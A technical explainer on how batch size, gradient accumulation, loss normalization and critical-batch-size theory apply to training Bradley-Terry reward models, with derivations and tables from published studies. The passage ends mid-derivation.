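# Batch size, gradient accumulation and loss normalization in Bradley-Terry reward model training

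## Training a reward model from pairs, and the three settings in question

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers usually build one from a language model and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response that a person or another model chose as better. The scores then guide the training of other language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fit a model's behavior to people's preferences.

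Training consists of small updates, each of which uses a batch of comparisons to calculate how the model's weights should change to fit them better, then changes the weights. Published recipes give a batch size, but a batch that large often does not fit on the hardware available to someone reusing the recipe. If a recipe uses 256 comparisons per batch and the graphics processor (GPU) has memory for only 8, an engineer can process 32 groups of 8 and add up the results before changing the weights once, which is called gradient accumulation. The engineer can instead use a batch of 8 and adjust another setting, most often the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. In either case, the engineer has to decide whether the method will produce the same reward model as the original recipe.

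Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a machine with eight GPUs. The batch size was 32 for models up to 8 billion parameters and 16 at 14 billion. At 32 billion it was 2, with 8 accumulation steps, for an effective batch size of 16. Nikulkov chose these values for computing efficiency and kept them constant among models of the same size, so comparisons of training methods within a size are fair. Comparisons between sizes are less clean because the batch size can change too. The standard reward model picked the right response in 90.3% of test pairs at 8 billion parameters and 93.2% at 14 billion, but the batch size also halved. The larger model probably explains most of that gain, though the design cannot separate the two effects.

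### From text to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a much smaller one, called the scalar head, which converts a hidden state into a single number. They apply it to the hidden state of the response's last token before any padding. In these models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last one reflects the whole text.

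In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained every weight of models built this way. *OR Else* (2026) describes a variant that takes less compute, which freezes a 1-billion-parameter language model and trains only a slightly deeper head of about a million weights.

The finished model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score; Aouad and colleagues took N as high as 8,192. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward that the language model learns to increase. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that first subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response's score would change nothing in either use.

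### The Bradley-Terry loss

The rule that connects scores to labels is much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, and it suits sports teams well. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score gives the form that reward models use. If the preferred response has score a and the other has score b, the model's probability for the observed label is

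P = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a − b is the margin. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(a − b) = log(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the modeled probability of the annotator's choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of log 2, about 0.693, so a reward model whose average loss stays near that value has learned little. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give a loss of 0.37 because only differences in scores matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement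 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this use with the original one. A public site that ranks chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each. In reward model data, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating separate scores would need on the order of N log N. The network can still score the responses because it computes each score from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. If a linear model replaces the network, the method reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

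### One label against a thousand targets

Language models are ordinarily trained with the next-token loss. For a text of T tokens, this is the sum of −log p(token t | all earlier tokens) for t from 2 to T, usually divided by the number of terms. Each term has its own target, the token that came next. The first token has nothing before it, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies 999 targets. When developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, they typically leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, and the number of targets then varies a good deal between examples.

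A comparison between two 1,000-token responses supplies one binary label. Under the next-token loss, the same 2,000 tokens would supply 1,998 targets for roughly the same amount of computation. This count exaggerates the gap in useful information, since neighboring tokens are far from independent and many are easy to predict. Still, a batch of 256 provides quite different amounts of supervision in the two settings.

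The single label still affects the whole network, because the score at the last token depends on every earlier token and the gradient flows back through all of them. But the loss does not directly constrain the scores at earlier positions. Nikulkov found that a standard reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model ranked 92.6% of test pairs correctly at the final token and 51.1%, about chance, halfway through the responses.

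### Batch size, accumulation and normalization

The gradient of the loss on one example is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A minibatch gradient is the average over B examples:

g = (1/B) × (gradient of example 1 + … + gradient of example B)

It serves as an estimate of the average over all the data, which would cost far too much to compute at every update.

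Memory limits how many examples a GPU can process at once. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* puts the weights, gradients and optimizer states of a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 gigabytes, already more than the 80 gigabytes of an H100 GPU. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients, and this memory grows in proportion to the number of examples. A comparison contains two sequences, so its activations take roughly twice as much memory as those of a single sequence of the same length.

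Engineers therefore split a batch into micro-batches, the sets of examples that one device handles in one forward and backward pass. With gradient accumulation, a device processes several micro-batches in turn and adds their gradients before the optimizer updates the weights. With data parallelism, several devices each hold a copy of the model (or share one), process different micro-batches at the same time and combine the gradients. The effective batch size is the number of examples used for one update, which NVIDIA writes as micro-batch size × number of data-parallel devices × accumulation steps. In Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, 8 examples per device and 4 accumulation steps give an effective batch size of 32 on one device. With eight such devices, it would be 256. Many layouts can give the same total. AMD's *Parallelism configuration guide* lists four that give 128, using 8 or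 16 GPUs and 4 to 16 accumulation steps.

Hugging Face says that gradient accumulation gives the same update as a larger batch but is no faster than a true large batch. Whether the updates match depends on loss normalization, the choice of what to divide the summed loss by. The divisor can be the number of tokens, sequences, comparisons or prompts, and each choice weights the data differently. If annotators rank four responses to one prompt and nine to another, the rankings yield 6 and 36 pairs. Dividing by the number of comparisons gives the second prompt six times the weight of the first, while averaging within each prompt and then across prompts gives them equal weight. In language model training, a mismatch between this divisor and the way programs split batches caused a well-known accumulation error.

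Reward model recipes vary widely in batch size and don't all count it in the same unit. *RLBFF* (2025) reports 128 responses per batch, or 64 comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a batch size of 256 for a reward model with 72 billion parameters. Nikulkov's batch size of 32 could be for each GPU or for all eight together, so the total is uncertain by a factor of eight.

| Recipe | Reported batch size | Learning rate |
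|---|---|---|
| *OR Else* | 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (head only) |
| Nikulkov | 32, or 16 for the two largest models | 10⁻⁵ |
| *RLBFF* | 128 responses | best of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Aouad and colleagues | 600 comparisons | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The models and datasets differ too much for the table to indicate a best value. The table shows no sign of learning rates rising with batch size, although raising the two together is a common rule of thumb.

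Batch size also determines how many updates a model gets. Developers usually train a reward model for one pass over the data because it tends to overfit on further passes. Aouad and colleagues' largest run used 300,000 comparisons in batches of 600, so it made 500 updates. A dataset of 8,000 comparisons allows 1,000 updates at a batch size of 8 but only about 31 at 256. A pretraining team can often make up for a larger batch by training on more text, but human comparisons are expensive, and a reward modeling team may not have any more.

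### SGD, Adam and clipping

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, an average of recent gradients, and v, an average of their squares. With the settings that Aouad and colleagues used, each update keeps 90% of the old m and 99.9% of the old v, and the rest comes from the new gradient and its square, respectively. After correcting for both averages starting at zero, Adam moves each weight by the learning rate × m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, the weight moves by about the learning rate at each update, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks relative to √v and the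 weight moves less. Most recipes use AdamW, a variant that also pulls the weights slightly toward zero in a separate step.

Many programs clip the gradient before the update. If its overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a limit, they scale the whole gradient down to that limit. Aouad and colleagues set the limit at 1, which is also the default in the reward trainer documented in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*.

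### Noise, equality and compensation

Discussions of batch size tend to mix three questions that need different kinds of evidence. One is how noisy the gradient is. A different draw of 32 comparisons would give a different gradient. A larger batch averages out more of this variation, but beyond a critical batch size the extra data saves few updates. The amount of noise depends on the model, the data and the loss, and measuring it takes experiments.

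Accumulation computes the same gradient as one large batch if it gives each comparison the same weight in the final sum as the large batch does. Writing out the divisions that the program performs shows whether it does. Whether the gradients match does not depend on how noisy they are, so an accumulated gradient can match the large-batch gradient exactly and still be a poor estimate if the large batch was too small.

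Changing another setting can sometimes compensate for a difference in gradients. If a program adds the average gradients of four equal micro-batches without dividing by four, then under plain SGD, a learning rate one quarter as large restores the intended update exactly. This correction fails when the oversized gradient exceeds the clipping limit, and it doesn't carry over to Adam because of Adam's division by √v. If an engineer drops accumulation and trains on 8 comparisons per update instead of 32, no learning rate can put the other 24 back into that update. A lower rate can at best spread the averaging over several updates, with the weights changing slightly between them.

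## Gradient noise and the critical batch size

Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates in one pass over the data. Whether the model still learns as much from that pass depends on how noisy its gradients are. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives a formula for this, which remains the usual starting point for choosing a batch size. The formula applies to any loss that is an average over examples, and for a reward model each example is a comparison.

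### The gradient as an estimate

Let G be the true gradient, averaged over the whole data distribution, and let g be the minibatch gradient, averaged over a batch of B examples. If the examples are drawn independently from that distribution, g is an unbiased estimate of G with covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight's gradient, and the other entries record how the gradients of two weights vary together.

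The trace tr(Σ), the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total variance. The average squared distance between g and G is therefore tr(Σ)/B, so a batch four times as large halves the typical distance.

### How much one update can achieve

SGD moves the weights θ to θ − εg. Here ε is the learning rate, unrelated to the small constant in Adam's formula. For a small move, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

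L(θ − εg) ≈ L(θ) − ε Gᵀg + ½ ε² gᵀHg

The term Gᵀg is the dot product of G and g. It gives the improvement the step would make if the slope of the loss stayed constant. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope changes. The last term grows with the square of the learning rate, so a step that is too long overshoots.

The next step is to average over all the batches that the program might have drawn. Since g averages to G, the middle term becomes −ε|G|², where |G|² is the squared length of G. In the last term, write g as G plus noise. The cross terms average to zero, G contributes GᵀHG, and the noise contributes tr(HΣ)/B:

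E[L(θ − εg)] ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Noise leaves the expected gain from the slope alone and increases the cost of overshooting, so a smaller batch calls for a smaller step. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best learning rate:

ε_best = |G|² / (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B) = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

In this formula, ε_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) is the best learning rate for a gradient without noise, and

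B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

is the gradient noise scale. With the best learning rate, the expected fall in the loss has the same denominator:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where ΔL_max = ½ |G|⁴ / (GᵀHG)

A learning rate more than twice the best one makes the loss rise on average.

Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. A batch of 100 then achieves 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of the largest possible progress per update. A batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 about 91%. Doubling the batch from 100 to 200 raises the figure from 9% to 17%, almost twice the progress for twice the data. Doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the figure from 91% to 95%.

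The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel from the formula:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The average squared error of g is B_simple/B times |G|², where B_simple is the simple noise scale and B is the batch size. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the error is typically as large as the true gradient. With a noise scale of 1,000 and a batch of 100, the squared error is ten times |G|², so each update is mostly noise. Training still works because the errors of successive updates tend to cancel. McCandlish and colleagues found that the two versions of the noise scale usually differed by a small constant factor.

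### Steps against examples

At batch size B, matching the progress of one noiseless update takes 1 + B_noise/B updates, which use B + B_noise examples in total. *Two Clocks* (2026), a paper on batch size in reinforcement learning, gives the result as this number of examples and stresses that it requires retuning the learning rate for each batch size.

The same sum works for a whole run. Let S_min be the number of noiseless updates needed to reach some target loss, and let E_min be the noise scale added up over those updates. A run at batch size B then needs

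S = S_min + E_min/B updates and E = E_min + B × S_min examples.

S_min is the floor that very large batches approach, and E_min is the floor for very small ones. Dividing each equation by its floor and subtracting 1 leaves E_min/(B × S_min) for updates and its inverse for examples, so the two multiply to 1:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

This relation holds even if the noise scale changes during the run, because it depends only on the noise scale's total. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min, which in the theory is the noise scale averaged over the noiseless updates. At that batch size both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of updates and examples.

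For illustration, take a target that needs at least 500 updates and at least 500,000 examples, so that the critical batch size is 1,000:

| Batch size | Progress per update, as a share of the maximum | Updates | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 5,500 | 550,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 550 | 5,500,000 |

A company with plenty of text and processors might accept the last row to finish sooner. A reward modeling team has a fixed number of comparisons, so it needs to know how much progress one pass can make. By the formula above, a pass over D comparisons makes as much progress as D/(B + B_noise) noiseless updates. Aouad and colleagues' largest run had 300,000 comparisons. If its noise scale were 1,000 (a number chosen only for illustration), one pass would equal 297 noiseless updates at a batch size of 10, 273 at 100, 150 at 1,000 and 27 at 10,000. Shrinking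 the batch below about a tenth of the noise scale gains almost nothing, but progress falls quickly as the batch grows beyond that point. In this theory, a larger batch never makes more progress on the same data, and its only benefit is fewer updates.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical batch size more strictly, as the batch size at which training needs 20% more examples than with a small reference batch. On the curve above, the number of examples exceeds its minimum by a fraction B/B_crit, so the 20% mark falls at one fifth of the critical batch size as McCandlish and colleagues define it. Published values that differ by a factor of five can therefore describe the same curve.

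### Estimating the noise scale

Neither G nor Σ is directly visible during training, but the lengths of gradients reveal both. On average, the squared length of a minibatch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, because noise makes small-batch gradients longer. Measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations in two unknowns, and McCandlish and colleagues solve them in an appendix:

|G|² ≈ (B_big |g_big|² − B_small |g_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

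tr(Σ) ≈ (|g_small|² − |g_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

Data-parallel training already computes both gradients, since each device computes its own and these are then averaged across all devices. Suppose eight GPUs process 8 comparisons each, and the squared gradient length averages 1.26 for a single GPU and 0.16625 for the combined gradient. The first formula gives (10.64 − 10.08)/56 = 0.01, and the second gives 1.09375/0.109375 = 10. The simple noise scale is therefore 10/0.01 = 1,000 comparisons.

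The subtraction in the first formula makes the method sensitive to small errors. If the single-GPU figure were 5% too high, the estimate of |G|² would drop to 0.001 and the noise scale would rise above 10,000. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep running averages of the noise scale's numerator and denominator over many updates before dividing.

An engineer with one GPU can use gradient accumulation instead, by recording the length of each micro-batch's gradient before adding that gradient to the total. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) lists this method among others. In the paper's simulations, the estimate for a given amount of data was always most precise when the small batch was as small as possible, and the size of the large batch made no difference. For a reward model, the ideal small batch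 would be a single comparison. If the program divides each micro-batch's loss by the number of accumulation steps, the engineer must undo that division before taking the length.

The measured noise scale also depends on the learning rate. At a low rate, the weights settle closer to the bottom of a valley in the loss, where G is small, so the noise scale looks large. McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 for part of a run, by changing the rate, the batch size or both. The noise scale rose by about the same factor and fell back when they restored the settings. Gray and colleagues repeated the test on a language model with 111 million parameters. They confirmed the effect of the learning rate, but changing the batch size did not have the predicted effect. A noise scale measured on a reward model with a badly tuned learning rate could be wrong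 by a large factor.

### Why the noise scale grows

The simple noise scale grows as the loss approaches a minimum, because the average gradient G shrinks while the gradients of individual examples still vary about as much. Since tr(Σ) stays roughly constant, halving the length of G quadruples the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that the noise scale also grows because a model learns the obvious patterns first, leaving a long tail of more complicated ones for later. In their language model, trained on the Billion Word text dataset, the critical batch size was about 700 tokens early on and 100,000 averaged over the run.

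Model size affects the noise scale mainly through the loss the model reaches. Language models of three sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss, but the larger ones eventually reached a lower loss and therefore a higher noise scale.

A constant batch size is therefore larger than ideal at the start of a run and smaller than ideal at the end. Under the theory, the batch size should grow in proportion to the square root of the noise scale. For an image classifier whose noise scale grew steadily, McCandlish and colleagues calculated that this would improve efficiency by only about 4%, though the gain looked larger in some of their tests.

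### The 2018 measurements

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained image classifiers, image generators, a language model and programs that played Atari games and Dota 2. For most tasks they tried a wide range of batch sizes, searched for the best learning rate at each, and counted the updates and examples needed to reach a series of targets. They fitted the hyperbola to these counts to get the critical batch size. They estimated the simple noise scale separately, from a single well-tuned run.

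The hyperbola fitted most tasks well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a small autoencoder that learned to reproduce photographs of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations for the five-player version of Dota 2. The top of that range is less certain than the rest, because they could not afford to measure the curve for that game and took the batch size its developers used as a lower bound. The following values are averages over training:

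| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, house numbers | images | 40 | 2 |
| Classifier, house numbers | images | 500 | 4,000 |
| Classifier, ImageNet photographs | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Language model, Billion Word | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | game frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale overestimated the critical batch size by a factor of eight for the house-number classifier, underestimated it by a factor of twenty for the autoencoder, and was close for the language model. Because critical batch sizes differ by a factor of many thousands, an engineer could still use a prediction this rough to judge whether one is in the hundreds or the millions. But it is too rough to settle a choice between 64 and 512 comparisons, which is the kind of choice reward modeling teams face.

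None of these units is a comparison, either. A comparison supplies a single label however many tokens it contains, so the batch size for a reward model has to come from the noise in the pairwise loss, not from the figure for the language model.

### Which assumptions pairwise training strains

Dividing Σ by B requires independent examples, and preference data can be far from independent. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The comparisons from one prompt were so correlated that shuffling them into a single dataset made the reward model overfit within one pass. OpenAI instead put all of a prompt's comparisons in the same batch, which held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

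A formula from survey statistics applies to such clusters. If each prompt supplies m comparisons whose gradients have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the batch average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. With 36 comparisons per prompt and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.5, so 2,304 comparisons reduce noise only as much as 512 independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 125. The theory mostly holds if batch size is counted in prompts instead of comparisons, because separate prompts are much closer to independent. Datasets with one comparison per prompt mostly avoid the problem.

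*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) singles out two other assumptions that are doubtful for both language models and reward models. One is that the optimizer is SGD, and the other is that the Hessian is well-conditioned, meaning that the loss curves about equally in all directions. Most reward model recipes use AdamW. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that Adam reduces in a special case to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Noise then does harm by flipping signs. In the paper's analysis, the effect of noise falls as one over the square root of B, and the noise scale becomes the square of a different ratio, the sum of the standard deviations of the weights' gradients divided by the sum of the absolute values of their means.

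The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found much larger values with Adam than with SGD plus momentum. McCandlish and colleagues used Adam for some of their tasks and still got the order of magnitude right, so the formula can be useful outside its assumptions, but they did not derive it for Adam.

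*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) shows in a simplified model that directions with different ratios of Hessian curvature to gradient noise can favor different rules for scaling the batch, so a single number can't describe them all. The curvature of the pairwise loss differs between directions. The loss depends only on differences in scores, so it is completely flat in the direction of the scalar head's bias term, if the head has one. This flat direction is harmless because it has no gradient and no noise. How much the curvature varies among the other weights has to be measured.

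The theory also assumes the dataset is much larger than the batch. Sampling a batch of B examples without replacement from a dataset of D gives the batch gradient a variance of Σ × (1/B − 1/D) around the dataset's average gradient, instead of Σ/B. Preference datasets are small, but usually large enough for this assumption. *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, trained reward models on sets of 80,000 and 270,000 pairs. With 80,000 pairs, the correction lowers the variance by 0.3% at a batch size of 256 and by 12.5% at 10,000. A bigger problem at 10,000 is that one pass over the data contains only 8 updates, which is probably too few however low the gradient noise is.

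A second pass over the data would supply more updates, but the theory assumes that every example is a fresh draw. Once a model has fitted a comparison, it gets little new information from it, and the gradient on old comparisons is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient on new ones. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, reports that its reward model's performance collapsed catastrophically on a second pass. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports its best results from a single pass, although *RewardBench 2* cites several groups that did well with two or more. Rankings can repeat responses even within one pass, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons. In language model pretraining, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that batch size and other parts of the recipe benefit from separate tuning when data repeats.

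Finally, the derivation covers how fast the training loss falls, but not how well the trained model generalizes. McCandlish and colleagues cite reports that large batches hurt generalization, along with a large study that found no such harm once the settings were properly tuned. In their own preliminary tests on small image datasets, the critical batch size for the test loss generally matched the one for the training loss, apart from a small dip at the very end. The distinction matters less during a single pass over independent comparisons, because each comparison is new when the model first scores it. But a reward model's users care about whether it ranks unfamiliar responses correctly and gives useful rewards in reinforcement learning, and the theory predicts neither.

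## What critical batch size measurements on language models show

The assumptions behind the noise scale formula don't hold in language model training, so several groups have measured the critical batch size directly by training models at many batch sizes and comparing the results. Nearly all of this work concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text.

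### Branching from a checkpoint

The older way to measure the critical batch size is to train a model from scratch at each batch size until it reaches a target loss, which takes a lot of compute. Merrill and colleagues instead started from checkpoints, or saved copies of a partly trained model, of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a language model with public pretraining data. From each checkpoint they launched several short runs, called branches, at different batch sizes. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the learning rate by √k, a common rule for Adam.

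Each branch trained on 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size was the largest one whose smoothed training loss was at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. The method doesn't depend on the optimizer or the shape of the loss, but it assumes that a branch whose loss has caught up after 2 billion tokens will stay caught up.

In both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose steeply over roughly the first 50,000 updates, and leveled off near 4,096 documents. Each document had 4,096 tokens, so the plateau is about 17 million tokens. This figure is approximate because the branches from later checkpoints used batch sizes spaced 1,024 documents apart.

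Merrill and colleagues also estimated the simple noise scale at checkpoints of both models, using the gradients of single documents and of batches of 64. It was several orders of magnitude below the measured critical batch size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two also changed differently over training, so multiplying the noise scale by a constant would not correct the estimate. In the 2018 measurements, the noise scale and critical batch size of a language model were much closer. Setting OLMo's batch size from its noise scale would have given a batch far smaller than necessary.

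### Batch size warmup

If the critical batch size starts small and grows, a run can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues tested this batch size warmup on the 1-billion-parameter model. They began with 1,024 documents per batch, then doubled the batch size to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion. At each doubling, they multiplied the learning rate by √2. Pretraining stopped at 608 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing in which the learning rate fell to zero. Two comparison runs kept the batch size constant.

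| Batch size (documents) | Updates saved | Loss before annealing | Loss after annealing | Task score after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The task score is the model's loss on the correct answers to standard test questions, in bits per byte, so lower is better.

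Warmup saved 43% of the updates and ended with the lowest training loss. But after annealing, the three runs' losses were within 0.008 of each other, and a difference below 0.01 counts as a tie in the branching method. The run with small batches did best on the test questions. The results support the claim that warmup does little or no harm, but they are too close to show that it improves the model. A constant batch of 4,096 saved 75% of the updates and raised the final training loss by only 0.002, even though it was far above the critical batch size early in the run.

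### The amount of data matters more than model size

Larger models usually train on more text, and a common guideline is about 20 tokens per parameter. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effects of model size and the amount of training data on critical batch size. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, in sequences of 512 tokens. For each model, they recorded the loss it reached with batches of 256 sequences at the end of a given token budget, then counted how many updates other batch sizes needed to reach the same loss.

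Zhang and colleagues use the stricter definition of the critical batch size, the batch size at which training needs 20% more tokens, with batches of 256 sequences as the baseline. Schedules that lower the learning rate over a run require its length to be set in advance, but they were trying to measure that length. They therefore kept the learning rate constant after a warmup and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out noise much as lowering the learning rate does.

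The critical batch size rose as the 0.47 power of model size when the data grew with the model, but only as the 0.087 power when the data was fixed at 3.07 billion tokens. For a single model with 302 million parameters, it rose as the 0.47 power of the number of tokens. By these fits, making the model eight times as large on the same data raises the critical batch size by 20%, while training the same model on eight times as much data raises it by a factor of 2.7.

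Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for each result. With suitable starting weights, very wide networks follow nearly the same training curve whatever their width, so the critical batch size should stop changing as they get wider. To explain the effect of data, they analyzed SGD on linear regression. The critical batch size grows as a power of the number of examples if label noise is the main source of error, but stays at one example, however much data there is, if the main source is slow convergence to the solution. The exponent therefore depends on the problem, and 0.47 was measured on one kind of text with one loss.

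### The fitted formula and its units

Later papers quote the fit for the 302-million-parameter model as

B* ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

where B* is the critical batch size and D the number of training tokens, both in tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used it to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, after subtracting 20% for safety and rounding down to a power of two. For D = 10 billion, which lies within the fitted range of about 1.7 to 25 billion, D^0.47 is about 50,100 and B* is about 1.15 million tokens.

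This version is probably about 30% too high because of mixed-up units. The original paper's text gives D in billions, but its table of forecasts can be reproduced only if D is in millions and B* is in sequences of 512 tokens. In those units, the formula gives 22.91 × 10,000^0.47, or about 1,740 sequences (0.89 million tokens), for 10 billion tokens. With both D and B* in tokens, the coefficient should be about 17.8. The safety margin in the 2025 paper happens to cover most of the error.

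### A second measurement

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same exponent with a different method. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, decaying the learning rate to zero and adjusting the weight decay (AdamW's pull on the weights toward zero) to the batch size. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of final loss against training tokens and used it to find how many tokens a target loss required. They then fitted the 2018 hyperbola to those token counts, which gave a critical batch size of 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens, where D is the minimum number of tokens needed to reach the target loss.

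At 10 billion tokens, this gives 4.0 million tokens per batch, about 4.5 times the figure from Zhang and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from the definition, because Bergsma and colleagues use the original one, at twice the minimum data. The curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted also show where the twofold point lies, so the two studies can be compared directly:

| Model and training tokens | Twofold point on the curves of Zhang and colleagues | Formula of Bergsma and colleagues |
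|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, 1.7 billion tokens | 1.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 302 million parameters, 6.1 billion tokens | 2.8 million | 3.2 million |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 24.6 billion tokens | 5.7 million | 6.1 million |

The values for the two larger models agree within about 15%, even though the studies used different text, sequence lengths and learning rate schedules. Over the same points, the first column rises fivefold and the second rises 3.4-fold. The match between the exponents 0.47 and 0.462 is therefore partly a coincidence of definitions.

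Earlier work related the critical batch size to the loss a model reaches. Bergsma and colleagues found that this relationship holds only among models with the same size or the same number of tokens per parameter. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly, but the small model has a higher critical batch size because it has used more data.

For their largest model, they needed only two runs. One used batches of 2,016 sequences and 23 tokens per parameter, and the other used 4,032 sequences and 30 tokens per parameter. Both ended at a loss of about 2.169. If two batch sizes B₁ and B₂ reach the same loss and the second needs r times as much data, the hyperbola gives

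B_crit = (B₂ − r × B₁) / (r − 1)

Here r is 30/23, so the critical batch size is about 4,600 sequences, or 9.4 million tokens. The two runs have to end at the same loss, though, which takes a good guess or a few attempts.

### The batch size with the lowest loss

A team with a fixed amount of text wants to know which batch size gives the lowest loss on it. This is the optimal batch size, and it is much smaller than the critical one. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes. With tuned weight decay, six of them gave these losses:

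| Batch size (sequences) | 63 | 252 | 504 | 1,008 | 2,016 | 4,032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.579 | 2.563 | 2.570 | 2.592 | 2.637 | 2.733 |

The optimal batch size is near 252 sequences, while their formula gives a critical batch size of about 2,100. Training near the critical batch size therefore raised the loss by 0.07. Increasing the batch size eightfold, from 63 to 504, changed the loss by less than 0.02.

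The rise at small batch sizes contradicts the 2018 theory, in which a smaller batch never makes worse use of the data. Bergsma and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect that very small batches need different settings for Adam's running averages.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that allows for an optimum. It splits the training data into batch size and number of updates and gives each its own term:

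L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ

N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and S the number of updates, and the other symbols are constants to be fitted. With D tokens in total, S = D/B, so a larger batch shrinks the third term and enlarges the fourth. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives the best compromise:

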